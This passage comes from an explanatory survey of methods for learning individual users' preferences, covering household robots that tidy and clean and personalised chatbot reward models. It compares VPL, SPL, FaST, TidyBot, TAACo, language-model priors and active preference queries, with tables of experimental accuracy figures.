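The encoder doesn't commit to a single z. It produces a bell curve of plausible values, q(z), which is wide when the answers reveal little. Training maximises

log P(her choices given z) − β × KL(q(z), p(z))

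where p(z) is a standard bell curve centred on zero, KL measures how far q(z) is from it, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so the learned scores for one user may run from 0 to 1 and those for another from 0 to 100. An agent trained to serve both would learn mostly from the user with the larger scores. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced the score of an outcome with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other outcomes, which always lies between 0 and 1.

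In one of their simulations, a robot put away kitchen objects for users who sorted them by different attributes, such as function or material. With VPL, the robot could follow each user's own attribute, although its accuracy depended on how many of the user's choices it had seen. Standard reward models produced one answer for everyone, and where one group was in the majority, that answer reflected only that group's preferences. The researchers also built a dataset of paired chatbot answers, keeping only pairs on which users could disagree. Some simulated users always preferred the more helpful answer and others the more honest one. VPL predicted 74.75% of their choices correctly, while a single reward model predicted 49.84%, no better than guessing. With four types of user, the figures were 61.49% and 53.48%.

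### When the model ignores the person

Later tests of VPL were less encouraging. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained it on the four-type data with newer language models. They found that the encoder produced the same bell curve for every user, so z carried no information about the user, and the reward model predicted choices about as well as one without a user vector. If this happened in a home robot, it would ask its owner eight questions, but the answers would not change how it cleaned.

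This failure, called *posterior collapse*, follows from the training objective. The penalty is zero if q(z) is identical to p(z) for everybody. Ignoring z makes the reward model less accurate, but it can still predict many choices from the full text of both answers. Early in training z is also unreliable, so the reward model learns to predict without it, and training then no longer improves the encoder.

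Kim and Kim looked for a way to tell a working encoder from a collapsed one. They took a user's comparisons and reversed every choice, which creates an imaginary user with opposite tastes. A collapsed encoder gave both users the same bell curve, while in a working one the centre of the curve changed sign and the width stayed the same. That makes sense, since the imaginary user has opposite preferences but has revealed just as much about them.

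Their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), trains the encoder to behave this way. The main term in its extra loss is

(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) / 2

where μ and μ′ are the centres for the real and the reversed user, and the cosine is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. The loss is therefore 1 for a collapsed encoder and 0 for a perfectly mirrored one. A second component bends the bell curve into a more flexible shape, so that it can represent several distinct types of user. It uses the information that reverses with the choices to shift the curve and the information that doesn't to stretch it. A third component lets the reward model rely on z more when z is informative and less when it isn't.

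The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly with the smaller of two language models.

| Test data | Single reward model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four types of user, up to eight comparisons each | 57.07 | 57.03 | 61.56 |
| The same, with a quarter of the choices reversed | – | 56.98 | 61.41 |
| The same, with two to four comparisons each | 56.94 | 56.92 | 58.12 |
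| Two types of user | 62.25 | 62.37 | 63.28 |

In the first row, none of the numbers in VPL's vector varied noticeably between users, while 82% of those in SPL's did. With the larger language model, SPL reached 62.21%, and 96% of the numbers in its vector varied. For that model, the mirrored loss helped little unless combined with the flexible curve.

SPL prevents the collapse, but the gain is about five percentage points, and it nearly disappears with two to four comparisons, which is the case that matters most for a household. A vector that varies between users doesn't guarantee better predictions either. On the two-type data, 88% of the numbers in VPL's vector varied, yet VPL was hardly better than a single reward model. These results don't directly contradict the ones from 2024, because the two tests were evidently not equally hard. A single reward model got 62% on Kim and Kim's two-type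 data and only 50% on the original version.

### One weight for each named feature

A hidden vector has to get its meaning from other people's data. FaST, which Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, developed for chatbots, avoids this by using features with names. It starts from a fixed questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible answers. A large language model reads the questionnaire, without seeing anyone's choices, and proposes 20 features on which the answers differ, such as humour. A small language model scores every answer on every feature from 1 to 5. The user then picks a favourite answer to each question, and FaST finds the weights that make those picks most probable under

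reward = weight 1 × score on feature 1 + … + weight 20 × score on feature 20

It learns only those 20 weights about a person. For a cleaning robot, the features might be dirt on the floor, objects out of place and smell. The weights could then describe an owner who minds only smell, even if no one else in the data was like her, but a person or a language model would still have to include smell in the list of features.

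The researchers tested FaST on fantasy game characters choosing one of three actions and on chatbot users choosing one of four explanations. After training on 64 choices per character and 50 per chatbot user, it predicted 69.4% and 75.3% of new choices. An ordinary reward model trained separately for each user got 96.0% and 99.6% of the training choices right but only 63.9% and 72.0% of the new ones, so it had largely memorised its examples. With a different underlying language model, however, FaST's lead shrank to 1.3 points on the game and 0.1 on the explanations. On the explanations, its accuracy held up with as few as 16 choices, and fitting all eight users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor.

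### Who is poorly served

The collaborative filter, NeatNet and VPL all penalise descriptions of a person that lie far from the average. Without such a penalty, a few noisy answers could make the estimate badly wrong. But the penalty also makes the method less accurate for unusual people, because it pulls their estimates towards the average.

Suppose the weight people put on dirt varies around the average with a standard deviation of 1, and each answer reveals an owner's weight with an error of standard deviation 2. After n answers, the best estimate lies n/(n + 4) of the way from the average to the estimate based on her answers alone, so after four answers it is halfway. If her weight is 0.5 above average, the robot's estimate will then typically be 0.25 too low, which she may never notice. If her weight is 4 above average, the estimate will typically be 2 too low, and after 36 answers it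 will still be 0.4 too low. No other rule has a smaller mean squared error across the whole population, so a designer who looks only at average accuracy will miss this problem.

Other people's data can also create a new kind of proxy. If everyone in the database who minds dirt also minds clutter, a short user vector will probably use one number for both. An owner who complains about dirt will then find her papers tidied away, though she never mentioned clutter. The two features are confounded across people instead of across rooms, and data from more people of the same kind would not separate them. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies more generally when differences between users help a learner identify what is best for each of them and when they don't.

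One unusual user in Thonet and colleagues' game is Grog, a half-orc barbarian who prefers direct, aggressive action. A language model had written all the available actions, and most were too civil for him. On a five-point scale of how well they fitted the character, his "preferred" options scored 2.87, against an average of 3.46 for all the characters. After learning Grog's weights, FaST generated new actions that scored 3.30, against an average of 3.55. FaST could infer what he liked from which unsuitable options he disliked least. Grog is fictional and a language model gave the scores, but an owner choosing between three rooms she finds dirty is in much the same position.

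### How much of the evidence comes from real people

| Method | Whose preferences it learned | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 1,284 people online | Held-out ratings, and 15 people's real shelves |
| NeatNet | 67 people | Eight people's scores and placements |
| VPL | Simulated users | Simulated users' choices |
| SPL | User types built from GPT-4's scores | Choices by the same types |
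| FaST | 18 characters and profiles, with GPT-4o choosing for them | GPT-4o's choices and a language model's scores |

Unlike the two older household studies, the three newer methods did not use real people. Poddar and colleagues say they had to build their own data because no large dataset of realistic preferences from diverse users existed yet. Existing datasets tend to have many people or many judgements from each person, but not both. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which tests how quickly a reward model adapts to new users, uses one dataset of 1,287 people with about six conversations each and another of 40 people with about 3,750 comparisons each.

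The largest test with real users suggests that personal data adds less than it does in simulations. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people in 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. They trained one model on everybody's ratings and another that also learned a vector for each person. Each participant then talked to four models without knowing which was which: these two, an untrained model, and one that had only a written description of the participant. People preferred the two trained models to the others, but the personal vector made only a marginal difference.

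So for these users, most of the benefit came from other people's preferences in general, and little came from working out which of those people each user resembled. This may not hold in homes. What someone asks a chatbot partly indicates the kind of answer they want, so even the pooled model could adapt to some extent, whereas a dirty floor doesn't show what standard its owner has. Some participants may also have changed their minds in two years. Still, the result is a reason not to judge these methods by how well they sort four artificial types.

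Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated people ranked the four models much as the real ones had. But they matched a particular person's choices far less closely than people match their own, and they were much more alike than real people. Simulated users can therefore show that one method is better than another overall, but they are weakest at reproducing individual preferences, which a personal reward model is supposed to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark checked with human evaluators, compares answers that are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit the user. Leading reward models performed poorly on it.

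### What people have to share

These methods need data from other people. The grocery table needed hundreds of people to say how they store food, which few would mind. NeatNet needs data on how people arrange their homes, and its vectors can reveal things they never mentioned, such as whether they are left- or right-handed. In a survey in *PRISM-X*, people were more favourable towards systems that ask for their preferences than towards ones that infer them from their history or personal details.

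A new owner can often keep her own data private. Once the numbers for the grocery pairs have been computed, fitting her own numbers takes 10 to 20 milliseconds on a laptop, so the robot could do it without sending anything out of the house. But if every owner did this, the database would never grow, and people with unusual standards would remain missing from it. FaST needs no one else's choices, so each user's answers can stay on their own device. TidyBot, a robot that tidies with the help of a language model, reportedly needs no dataset of other people's preferences either.

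## What can a language model's general knowledge contribute?

A robot can take its prior from a large language model instead of from other people's answers. The model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, and it picks up much of what people have written about their homes, such as that socks usually go in a drawer. It also connects words such as "fragile" or "winter clothes" with thousands of objects, so it can propose rules that no designer listed in advance.

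### One rule from four placements

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *TidyBot*, using a language model from the GPT-3 family. In their example, a person puts a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. The researchers wrote these placements as lines of computer code and had the model complete a comment summarising them. The model wrote that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet. The researchers then gave the model this summary and a list of new objects, and it assigned black socks to the closet.

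The researchers wrote 96 scenarios to measure how well such rules carry over to new objects. The scenarios were set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries, and each had two to five places to put things, with two example objects and two new objects for every place.

| What decided where a new object went | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|
| The model's common sense, without examples | 45.6% |
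| The most similar example in WordNet, a hand-made dictionary of word relations | 67.5% |
| The model, from the examples directly | 78.5% |
| The most similar example according to CLIP, a network trained on images and captions | 83.7% |
| The model, from its own summary | 91.2% |
| The model, from a summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Common sense alone did badly because the scenarios contained many different ways of sorting. The examples helped a good deal, and summarising them first helped further. In the clothes example, when the model went straight from the four placements to new objects, it put black and navy socks in the drawer and a beige shirt in the closet, although the person had put a yellow shirt in the drawer. It gave the same three answers when it had no examples. Writing down a rule first seems to have kept the model closer to the person's habits. But the rule has to be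 general. An older model tended to list the example objects in its summary, and its accuracy on new objects was only 75.7%.

Wu and colleagues also built a robot that picked objects up from the floor and put them away. It put 85.0% of 240 objects in the right place. The language model chose correctly for every object that the overhead camera located. The failures came from three other steps, whose success rates multiply to 85%. The camera located 92.5% of the objects, the image classifier recognised 95.5% of those located, and the arm succeeded with 96.2% of those recognised.

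### Which other rules fit?

The four placements cover light shirts, light socks and dark shirts, but not dark socks. The person may sort by colour, as the model concluded, or may hang up dark shirts and keep everything else in the drawer. The two rules differ only for dark socks, which made up two of the four new objects in the example. Colour may also be irrelevant, and the two shirts may be in the closet because they are for work or were expensive.

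All these rules fit the four placements equally well, so only the prior can favour one over another. The language model supplies that prior, but nobody can inspect it. The summary presents one rule as if it were the only possibility, so a robot that follows it will put the black socks in the closet without checking first.

The benchmark can't show how often this goes wrong with real people, because its writers chose the correct answer for each scenario. Of the 96 scenarios, 86 involved general categories, such as clothes and toys. The summaries did worst, at 85.6%, in the 27 scenarios that involved an attribute such as material. The 91.2% therefore partly measures how well the rules the model tends to infer match the rules the researchers considered natural.

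In a separate study, 40 people compared the placements based on summaries with those based on CLIP. They preferred the summaries 46.9% of the time and CLIP 19.1% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. But they were judging which placements fitted somebody else's examples, so they had to guess the rule as well.

### Real shelves are less tidy than rules

*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) tested language models on the habits of 72 real people. Each person arranged six sets of objects online in a pantry, fridge, bathroom cabinet, dresser or display shelf. The robot saw five of a person's arrangements and had to complete the sixth. These people were less consistent than imaginary people who follow fixed rules. Someone might put the peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions before settling on the one with the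 bread.

TidyBot's method, using GPT-4, chose the person's own place for an object 44% of the time. This version was at a disadvantage because it summarised only one of the five arrangements and ignored what was already on the shelves. A method that described all five arrangements in a single text reached 53%, but it tended to overgeneralise and crowd similar objects together. The researchers' own method reached 59%. It wrote rules for each arrangement, merged them into a list that could give an object several acceptable places, and chose among those places based on what was already on the shelves. Collaborative filtering and NeatNet, which learn from other people's arrangements, both reached 28%, though NeatNet had little data to learn from in each environment.

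These percentages probably underrate how satisfied an owner would be with each method, because only the place the person actually used counted as correct, even if they would have accepted another. The researchers also showed 108 raters some of the predicted arrangements. In environments with several kinds of surface, such as a table and shelves, 61% of the raters thought the best method had matched the person's preferences perfectly. In the other environments, about 40% did.

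*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) also reached 59%, using a small model trained from scratch on one person's five arrangements. That model had no other information about pantries or fridges. When GPT-4 instead placed the 23% of objects for which the small model's predictions were least certain, accuracy rose to 61%. GPT-4's general knowledge therefore added only two points after five full arrangements. It should help more with objects the person has never placed, because the small model has no training data on them.

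The same researchers created ten imaginary types of user with unusual habits, such as keeping everything on low surfaces or leaving most objects out of the arrangement. For these users, a different language model, Llama 3.3, chose the right place for 30% of the objects that belonged somewhere, compared with 17% for the small model. But Llama correctly left alone only 22% of the objects that users didn't want placed, compared with 56% for the small model. The evidence is limited because another language model generated the users' arrangements. The small model may also have scored well on leaving objects alone partly because it did so too often.

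### Describing the chore instead of the person

Patel and Chernova give the language model a narrower job. Their system, TAACo, decides whether a robot should do a chore now, do it later, remind the person about it or leave it. It divides the decision into two steps:

1. GPT-4 scores how well concepts such as "fragile" or "mundane" fit each part of the chore, meaning the action, the wider activity, the objects and the rooms. It gives scores from 1 to 10 without any information about the person.
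2. A small neural network turns these scores into one of the four decisions, taking account of circumstances such as whether the person is asleep or has guests. The network learns only from that person's feedback.

Suppose an owner tells the robot not to dust a porcelain jar because it could break. The network can learn from this to leave fragile things to her, and it can then use GPT-4's scores to apply the same rule to a wine glass she has never mentioned. If her reason involves a concept missing from the list, the system adds it.

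The tests used Patel and Chernova's interviews with five older adults, who agreed little about which chores a robot should take over. Each person discussed 74 to 85 chores and gave reasons for many of their answers. After 40 pieces of feedback, TAACo made the right decision for 71% of new chores. The figure was about 61% for GPT-4 when it received the same feedback and decided directly, and 46% for a system that turned people's explanations into explicit rules. With less feedback, TAACo and GPT-4 did about equally well, because GPT-4's predictions of what people usually want were still useful.

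The concepts and the reasons both improved accuracy, which fell from 71% to 58.5% when the researchers replaced the concept scores with general-purpose word vectors, and to 64% when they stopped training the network on people's reasons. GPT-4 and TAACo also made different mistakes. In most of its errors, GPT-4 did a chore that the person wanted it to leave. TAACo did this in 9% of cases, and more often skipped a chore it should have done, which is usually easier to fix.

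In the first step, GPT-4 can still substitute a typical view of a chore for the person's own. For example, it scored a pot as involving an open flame. One interviewee was particular about cooking and wanted to mix cake batter herself, while another trusted the robot to follow a recipe, but GPT-4 gives everyone the same score for whether being particular about food extends to cake batter. When Patel and Chernova corrected the scores using the reasons people had given, accuracy rose to 89%. A robot couldn't reach that figure in practice, because it wouldn't have the owner's reasons for a chore she had never discussed. Still, much of the remaining error evidently came from how GPT-4 applied the concepts, not from a lack of feedback. All these percentages are rough, because the study had only five people.

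A language model can also suggest why a person behaved differently in two similar situations. In a test from *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), someone steered a four-legged robot straight across a shirt on the floor but around a drill. GPT-4 looked for a hidden preference that would explain the difference, such as avoiding electronics, and the robot then avoided a laptop too. Avoiding sharp objects would have explained the detour equally well, but a robot with that rule might have stepped on the laptop.

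In simulation, the method did significantly better than the alternatives in four of nine cases. For all nine, the researchers had chosen preferences that most people share, such as avoiding a hot stove. For personal matters such as a favourite food, GPT-4 spread its probabilities over several guesses, and the system asked the person instead. In tests based on the answers of 12 people, asking worked better than relying on GPT-4's best guess.

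### Where newer models still fail

In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues tested models newer than GPT-3 and GPT-4 on a benchmark called Preference-based Planning. The main experiments used two groups of the benchmark's 290 preferences. One group has 135 rules about where things go and how to handle them, such as keeping fruit in the fridge, and the other has 80 rules about the order of tasks, such as washing up before cooking. In each test, a model received three demonstrations from simulated homes and a vague instruction for a new scene, and had to plan a robot's actions. The demonstrations had no labels, and each could show several habits at once, so the model had to work out which habit mattered for the instruction.

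The benchmark measures error as the number of actions one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. Suppose an owner keeps apples in the fridge. The correct plan has six actions: go to the apple, pick it up, go to the fridge, open it, put the apple inside and close it. If the robot goes to the apple, picks it up, carries it to the table and puts it down, correcting its plan takes two replacements and two insertions, so the error is 4. Every action has the same weight, so failing to wash an apple adds as much error as an unnecessary trip to the sink.

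The researchers compared three ways of planning. In the first, the model planned directly from the demonstrations. In the second, it stated the preference it had inferred, then planned from that statement. In the third, the researchers told it the true preference. GPT-5.5 read written records of the demonstrations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro watched frames from the videos. The table gives the average number of corrections.

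| | GPT-5.5, placement | GPT-5.5, order | Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement | Gemini 3.1 Pro, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans from the demonstrations | 6.07 | 21.92 | 8.72 | 24.51 |
| States the preference first | 2.41 | 12.48 | 4.28 | 12.57 |
| Is told the preference | 0.14 | 9.77 | 0.16 | 10.24 |
| Length of the correct plan | 15.8 | 35.9 | 15.8 | 35.9 |

When GPT-5.5 was told the person's preference on placement rules, it made about one mistake in every seven plans. It could evidently follow the preference, and nearly all its other errors came from failing to work out what the person wanted. Xu and colleagues conclude that inferring preferences is the bottleneck, but this is less convincing for the order of tasks. Telling GPT-5.5 the preference there reduced corrections only from 12.48 to 9.77, so most of the error came from planning a long sequence of actions.

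Stating the preference first reduced GPT-5.5's error on placement rules by more than half. Like TidyBot's summaries, this step makes the model commit to a rule before it acts. But when the researchers asked Gemini to consider the preference without writing it down, its placement error fell from 8.72 to 4.56. Having Gemini write the preference down lowered the error only slightly more, to 4.28. Most of Gemini's improvement therefore came from being prompted to consider the preference at all.

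The second complication is that the model chose the preference from a list of all the possible preferences. The prompt for planning directly from the demonstrations did not include this list, so part of the improvement may have come from seeing the options. A household robot would not have such a list, and even if it had one, its owner's preference might not be on it.

The researchers also tested how well the models could name the preference without any demonstrations. GPT-5.5 still named 82% of the placement rules correctly, compared with 92% with demonstrations. For the order of tasks, its accuracy was 19% without demonstrations and 78% with them. Xu and colleagues attribute the 82% to common sense about where things belong. The scenes may also have given hints, because the researchers had stocked them with objects relevant to the preference. Since GPT-5.5 could guess most of the placement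 rules without watching the person, the 92% probably overstates how well it would do for someone with an unusual preference, such as the benchmark's example of keeping fruit on the bed.

Video made the task much harder, and a robot that learns from its own camera has to work from video. Gemini, which was given video, identified only 63% of the placement rules and 52% of the order rules. When the demonstrations showed someone washing fruit before cutting it, Gemini often left out the washing if it planned directly from them. Gemini also depended more on the surroundings than GPT-5.5 did. It identified 68% of the order rules when the test took place in the same room as the demonstrations, 16 percentage points more than in a different scene. GPT-5.5 lost only 9 points when the scene changed.

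The strongest models in these tests, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the newest. Earlier results from the same project suggest that a newer model alone might not close the gap. When the models stated the preference first, the error on placement rules was 2.26 for GPT-4.1, 2.18 for GPT-5.2 and 2.41 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 was no improvement. For task order, the error fell from 14.19 with GPT-4.1 to 12.48 with GPT-5.5. Stronger models might still do better on both.

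### When the typical answer replaces the personal one

Like the robot that put the beige shirt in the closet, chatbots sometimes choose a preference that would be common sense for the request instead of looking at what the user has wanted before. *CUPID* (2025), which calls this error "shallow inference", tested whether language models could infer what a user wanted from earlier conversations. None had an F-score above 60%, and most scored below 50%. Llama 3.1 often made shallow inferences. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, made them less often but tended to draw on the wrong conversations. *PREDICT* (2024) had already criticised methods that use a language model's first guess at a preference without refining it, because the results were too generic to capture a person's particular preferences.

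Before the owner has said anything, the typical answer may still be the robot's best guess. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, measured how useful such a guess is, using seven sets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. For most sets, they asked a language model questions whose answers were amounts of money, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. They converted the answers into weights for a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows more than two options. They then centred a bell-shaped prior on these weights and used Bayes' rule to update it with each choice the person made.

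Before the first observed choice, this prior predicted people's decisions 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than one centred on zero. The largest gain, on journeys in London, slightly overstates the benefit, because the prior centred on zero did worse there than random guessing. The advantage faded quickly, and in three of the seven datasets a single observed choice removed it.

The researchers then asked how many people one would have to survey to get a prior as good as the language model's. Judged by accuracy, it took about six people at most, except for beer, where it took about 65. On a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence, it took between about 6 and 40. Telling the model the person's age, income and similar details made little difference in most of the datasets, so it mainly contributed knowledge about the kind of choice, not about the individual. If the same holds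 for housework, a robot maker who can survey fifty households should probably do that instead of relying on a language model. But nobody has surveyed people about most of the odd jobs a robot will meet, and for those the robot may have only the model's guess.

The robot's confidence in that guess matters as much as the guess itself. Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model for a plausible range around each answer. In the travel data they used for development, they had to widen these ranges about 16-fold before the method learned from a person's choices as quickly as it did with a fixed, broad prior.

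Such overconfidence can greatly slow the robot's learning. In the earlier example, where people's weights on dirt vary with a standard deviation of 1, four answers moved the robot's estimate halfway from the average to the value the owner's answers indicate. If the robot uses a standard deviation of 1/16 instead, its estimate moves n/(n + 1,024) of the way after n answers, so getting halfway takes 1,024 answers. An owner with an unusual standard could correct this robot for years and see little change.

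It may also be unwise to leave the updating to the language model. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) had small language models recommend flights to a simulated traveller whose preferences they had to infer from earlier choices. Without special training, the main model, Gemma 2, agreed with the ideal Bayesian recommendation about a third of the time, as often as if it had guessed among the three flights. Training it on the traveller's true choices raised agreement to 69%. Training it instead on an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations raised agreement to 84%, although some of those recommendations turned out to be wrong. They were reasonable given what the assistant had seen, so the model probably learned more from them about how much to conclude from a few choices.

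Arcanjo and colleagues found a similar weakness. When their language model predicted a person's next choice directly from earlier ones, it was never significantly more accurate than applying Bayes' rule to the model's prior, and it was up to 18 points less accurate. Both studies used fairly small models, and larger ones may update better. For now, it is safer to use the language model only for the starting guess, with a wide margin of error, and to update that guess from the owner's judgements by Bayes' rule.

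Even then, the guess works better for some owners than for others. Peng, Bobu and colleagues note that text from the internet is biased and does not represent people's preferences around the world. An owner with common habits doesn't have to explain the obvious, but a blind owner who keeps each object in an exact place may have to correct the robot repeatedly, because it makes a new guess about where each unfamiliar object usually goes. A written rule makes these corrections easier, because she can read it, or have the robot read it aloud, and change it once for all the objects it covers.

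## Which question should the agent ask next?

A robot that starts with a guess from a survey or a language model still has to correct it using its owner's judgements, but it can ask for them instead of waiting for her to offer them. It can show her a room, or a picture of one, and ask whether the room is clean. She will answer only so many questions before she loses patience, so it matters which rooms the robot picks.

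The usual way to compare questions is by *information gain*, the amount by which the robot expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty. It measures that uncertainty as *entropy*, in bits:

H = −(the sum of p × log₂ p over all hypotheses)

where p is the probability of each hypothesis. H is 0 when one hypothesis is certain. Take the four earlier hypotheses, that the owner requires only objects in place (O), only a floor free of dirt (F), both, or at least one of the two. When they are tied at 0.25 each, H is 2 bits. To score a question, the robot works out what H would be after each possible answer, averages the results by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the average from the present H.

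Another tidy, spotless room is clean under all four hypotheses, so the agent would learn nothing by asking about it. A tidy but dirty room is clean under O and "either" and messy under F and "both". An error-free answer would leave two hypotheses tied and reduce the entropy from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit. If the owner misjudges one room in ten, the answer leaves probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, which have an entropy of 1.47 bits, so the gain falls to about 0.53 bits.

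If she makes no mistakes, the robot can identify her standard with two questions, first about a tidy but dirty room and then about an untidy but spotless one. "Clean" then "messy" means O, "messy" then "clean" means F, "messy" twice means "both", and "clean" twice means "either". If she makes one error in ten, the robot can be 81% sure of her standard after the same two answers. Asking about three rooms of each kind and taking the majority answer for each would identify it about 94% of the time, provided her mistakes are independent.

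The best question also depends on what the owner has already told the robot. After the owner's remark about the tidy but dirty living room, asking about a second room of that kind would give the robot only 0.21 bits of information, while asking about an untidy but spotless one would still give it 0.53 bits.

### Choosing comparisons automatically

A *preference query* shows the person two options and asks which she prefers. *Active preference learning* chooses these queries by calculation. In the version that Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues introduced for robots in 2017, the reward is a weighted sum of listed features, and the robot has to find the weights. It repeats four steps:

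1. It draws many possible sets of weights from its current belief.
2. For each candidate pair of options, it uses a choice model such as Bradley–Terry to predict what a person with each set of weights would answer, and scores the pair.
3. It shows the person the pair with the highest score.
4. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

Sadigh and colleagues scored a pair of options by *volume removal*, roughly the share of the possible weights that the answer is expected to eliminate. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that two identical options get the highest possible score. This happens because volume removal favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict, and it can't predict which of two identical rooms the owner will pick. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually stopped at some other question. Even then, the options could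 be nearly the same, such as reaching for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

Information gain avoids this, as one can see by writing it in a second, equivalent way:

information gain = H(her answer) − (the average of H(her answer) if the robot knew her weights)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about which room she will choose, and the second is her own uncertainty. If the two rooms are identical, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. Suppose instead that the robot thinks it equally likely that she values a clean floor at 2 points and tidiness at 1, or the reverse. Asking her to compare an untidy but spotless room with a tidy but dirty one then gains 0.16 bits, because she would pick the room she values more only 73% of the time. If the larger value were 4 points, the choice would be easier for her and the gain would be 0.72 bits. The most informative questions therefore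 tend to be those that are easy for her to answer but whose answers are hard for the robot to predict.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both scores with 15 people in two simulators and 12 people using a physical robot. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the simulators, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. To encourage consistent answers, the researchers had first asked everyone to rank the features, so the participants may have been clearer about their standards than most owners are.

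The robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for the person's time or effort from each question's gain, and stop when the result is negative for every question. Suppose the robot has heard the living-room remark, and the owner then calls an untidy but spotless room clean. The probability of F is now 81%, and no further question about a single room gains more than 0.21 bits. If the penalty is 0.3 bits a question, the robot should stop there.

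However, an answer can provide many bits of information and still be of little use to the owner. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) argues that a robot should ask only about differences that affect its behaviour, and skip questions that only refine its estimate of the exact weights. If the robot already tidies every room it mops, and nobody minds, it has no reason to ask whether the owner insists on both.

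### When the robot starts out wrong

A robot can ask fewer questions if it first watches the person do the task and then uses preference queries to learn the details, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proposes. But people can't attend to everything while they demonstrate. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug level and well away from a laptop, but pay no attention to how close it passes to another person. The robot may then conclude that this distance doesn't matter.

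Standard active learning is slow to discover such a mistake because it calculates information gain from the robot's own beliefs. Suppose a robot is wrongly 99% sure that its owner ignores clutter, and she answers one question in ten incorrectly. The robot calculates that a question about clutter would yield only 0.025 bits of information, while a question about something it considers a toss-up would yield 0.53 bits, so it asks about the toss-up first.

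In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot works out which features its teacher neglected before it asks anything. It sorts the features into three groups and gives each group a different prior. To set these priors, it first fits a bell curve to the weights inferred from the demonstrations, then edits the curve. In the table, precision is 1 divided by the variance, so high precision means a confident belief.

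| Group | How the robot identifies it | Edited belief about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | From how the feature varies in the demonstrations | Unchanged |
| Poorly taught | From how the feature varies in the demonstrations | Precision of 0, so the robot starts with no opinion |
| Irrelevant | GPT-5.2 calls it irrelevant in most of ten separate replies | Centred on 0, with precision c × τ |

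Here c is the fraction of the ten replies that called the feature irrelevant, and τ is the median precision among the well-taught features. If all ten replies call an apple on the table irrelevant, the robot becomes about as confident that the apple doesn't matter as it is about what the person taught well. The robot then uses ordinary active learning to choose the questions with the highest information gain. These are about the poorly taught features, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns them.

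The tests used two simulated scenes, in which a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four features that mattered and four objects that didn't. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, with 20 combinations across the two scenes. The score was the true reward of the 20 movements the robot rated highest. On average, the edited prior scored 13.0% higher than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

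Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so discarding misleading evidence about the neglected ones accounted for much of the gain. However, when the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it threw away good evidence and started out worse. The researchers also tried the method on a kitchen scene with a knife, a stove and a cat, and ran the results on a physical arm. Even after ten questions, a robot using standard active learning carried the knife closer to whichever the demonstrations had neglected, the cat or the stove.

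### Telling the person what to look at

The robot can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop. Merker and colleagues had the robot do this and ask the person to focus on that feature when comparing the two movements. When it interprets the answer, it assumes that the person ignored everything else.

Twelve people tried the coffee task with and without the edited prior, and with and without this explanation. They answered ten questions for each of two neglected features in every condition. The edited prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. But participants didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they had no significant preference among the four conditions.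 The test favoured the method because the researchers told everyone the true objectives and gave the robot the correct grouping of features.

In simulation, adding the explanations to standard active learning made it level off at a lower score than it reached without them. With the edited prior and one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. Someone who looks only at the distance to the laptop reveals nothing about how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. As answers accumulate, the robot gives the distance more weight, and because the method limits the total size of the weights, the other weights shrink. Likewise, an owner asked to look only at the floor never shows whether she would accept a cluttered table in exchange for a cleaner floor.

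One participant noticed the problem and was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Explanations probably helped real people more than simulated people because simulated people attended to every feature perfectly unless told otherwise. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot resolves each feature, but they haven't tested when to do so.

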